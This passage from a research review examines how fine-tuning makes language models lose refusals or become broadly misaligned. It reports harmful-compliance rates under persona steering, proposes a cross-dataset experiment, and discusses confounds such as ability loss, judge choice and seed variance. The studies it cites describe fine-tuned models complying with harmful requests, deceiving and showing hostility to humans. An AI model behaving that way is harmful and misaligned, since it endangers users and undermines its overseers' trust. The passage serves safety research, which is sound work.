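The closest result so far is from Tang, Murillo and colleagues' *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches them to hallucinate, or confidently invent facts. During training they applied the kind of persona steering that Kaczér and colleagues tested, but with a hallucination direction. Models trained without steering helped with most harmful requests. The table compares them with models trained under the strongest steering.

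| Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering protected refusals much more than it prevented hallucination, so a direction extracted for one trait can affect whether training removes refusals. This somewhat supports the idea that a change in the model's character contributes to lost refusals. But a model that invents answers also answers whatever it is asked, so the direction may partly represent willingness to comply.

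The effect was not general either, since a sycophancy direction produced small changes that differed between tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, it left compliance unchanged on one set of harmful requests and raised it from 42% to 59% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each condition once and did not compare their directions with random ones. They also added a direction, whereas the proposed test would remove a subspace.

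### Both tests on one set of models

The final experiment would train copies of one aligned model, each on a different dataset: harmful requests with harmful answers, everyday instructions, bad advice, insecure code or good advice. Each copy would then take a refusal test and answer open-ended questions, and the same judges would score both. If loss of refusals and broad misalignment share a cause, they should rise in a similar ratio whatever the training data. If they have different causes, some datasets should raise one and leave the other almost unchanged.

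Betley and colleagues' comparison of insecure-code models with jailbroken ones suggests different causes. Domingues and colleagues came closest to a systematic comparison, testing 104 fine-tuned models on both open-ended questions and items that call for a refusal. The usual misalignment rate accounted for 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. However, they chose all 13 datasets for their ability to induce emergent misalignment and included none simply to remove refusals.

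*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also describes a suite that combines emergent-misalignment questions with the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Running such a suite on models trained only to comply as well would directly test whether the failures share a cause.

### Confounds

Loss of ability can look like misalignment. Gupta and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may damage general reasoning or earlier alignment without giving the model a new persona, and that few studies check a broad range of abilities. Domingues and colleagues found that the most misaligned model they tested, Ministral-3-14B, also lost the most ability. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much but was only moderately misaligned, so damage alone does not explain the results.

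Ability tests can miss other damage from fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B's average ability score rose by one point after fine-tuning, while its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points. The misalignment rate excludes incoherent answers, so the remaining answers may be unrepresentative. Every experiment should report ability, coherence and refusals alongside misalignment.

The choice of judge can change the outcome too. On 200 answers, Li and colleagues' judge had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human scores. To depend less on one judge, Domingues and colleagues use two from different model families and calculate the change from the original model separately for each judge. They also average over all the scores a judge is likely to give, instead of sampling one.

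Relying on single training runs is another weakness. Cao and colleagues repeated each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds. Harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. A difference that large could reverse the conclusion of any of the six experiments.

Much of the internal evidence also comes from small models. Nadaf studied one model with 14 billion weights, and Haseeb and Tahir studied one with 3 billion. It is unclear how the structures they found change with scale. Schreiber and Goldstein found stronger misalignment in larger models, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size between 4 and 70 billion weights. Comparing several sizes within one model family would help isolate the effect of scale, because models from different families also differ in their data and post-training.
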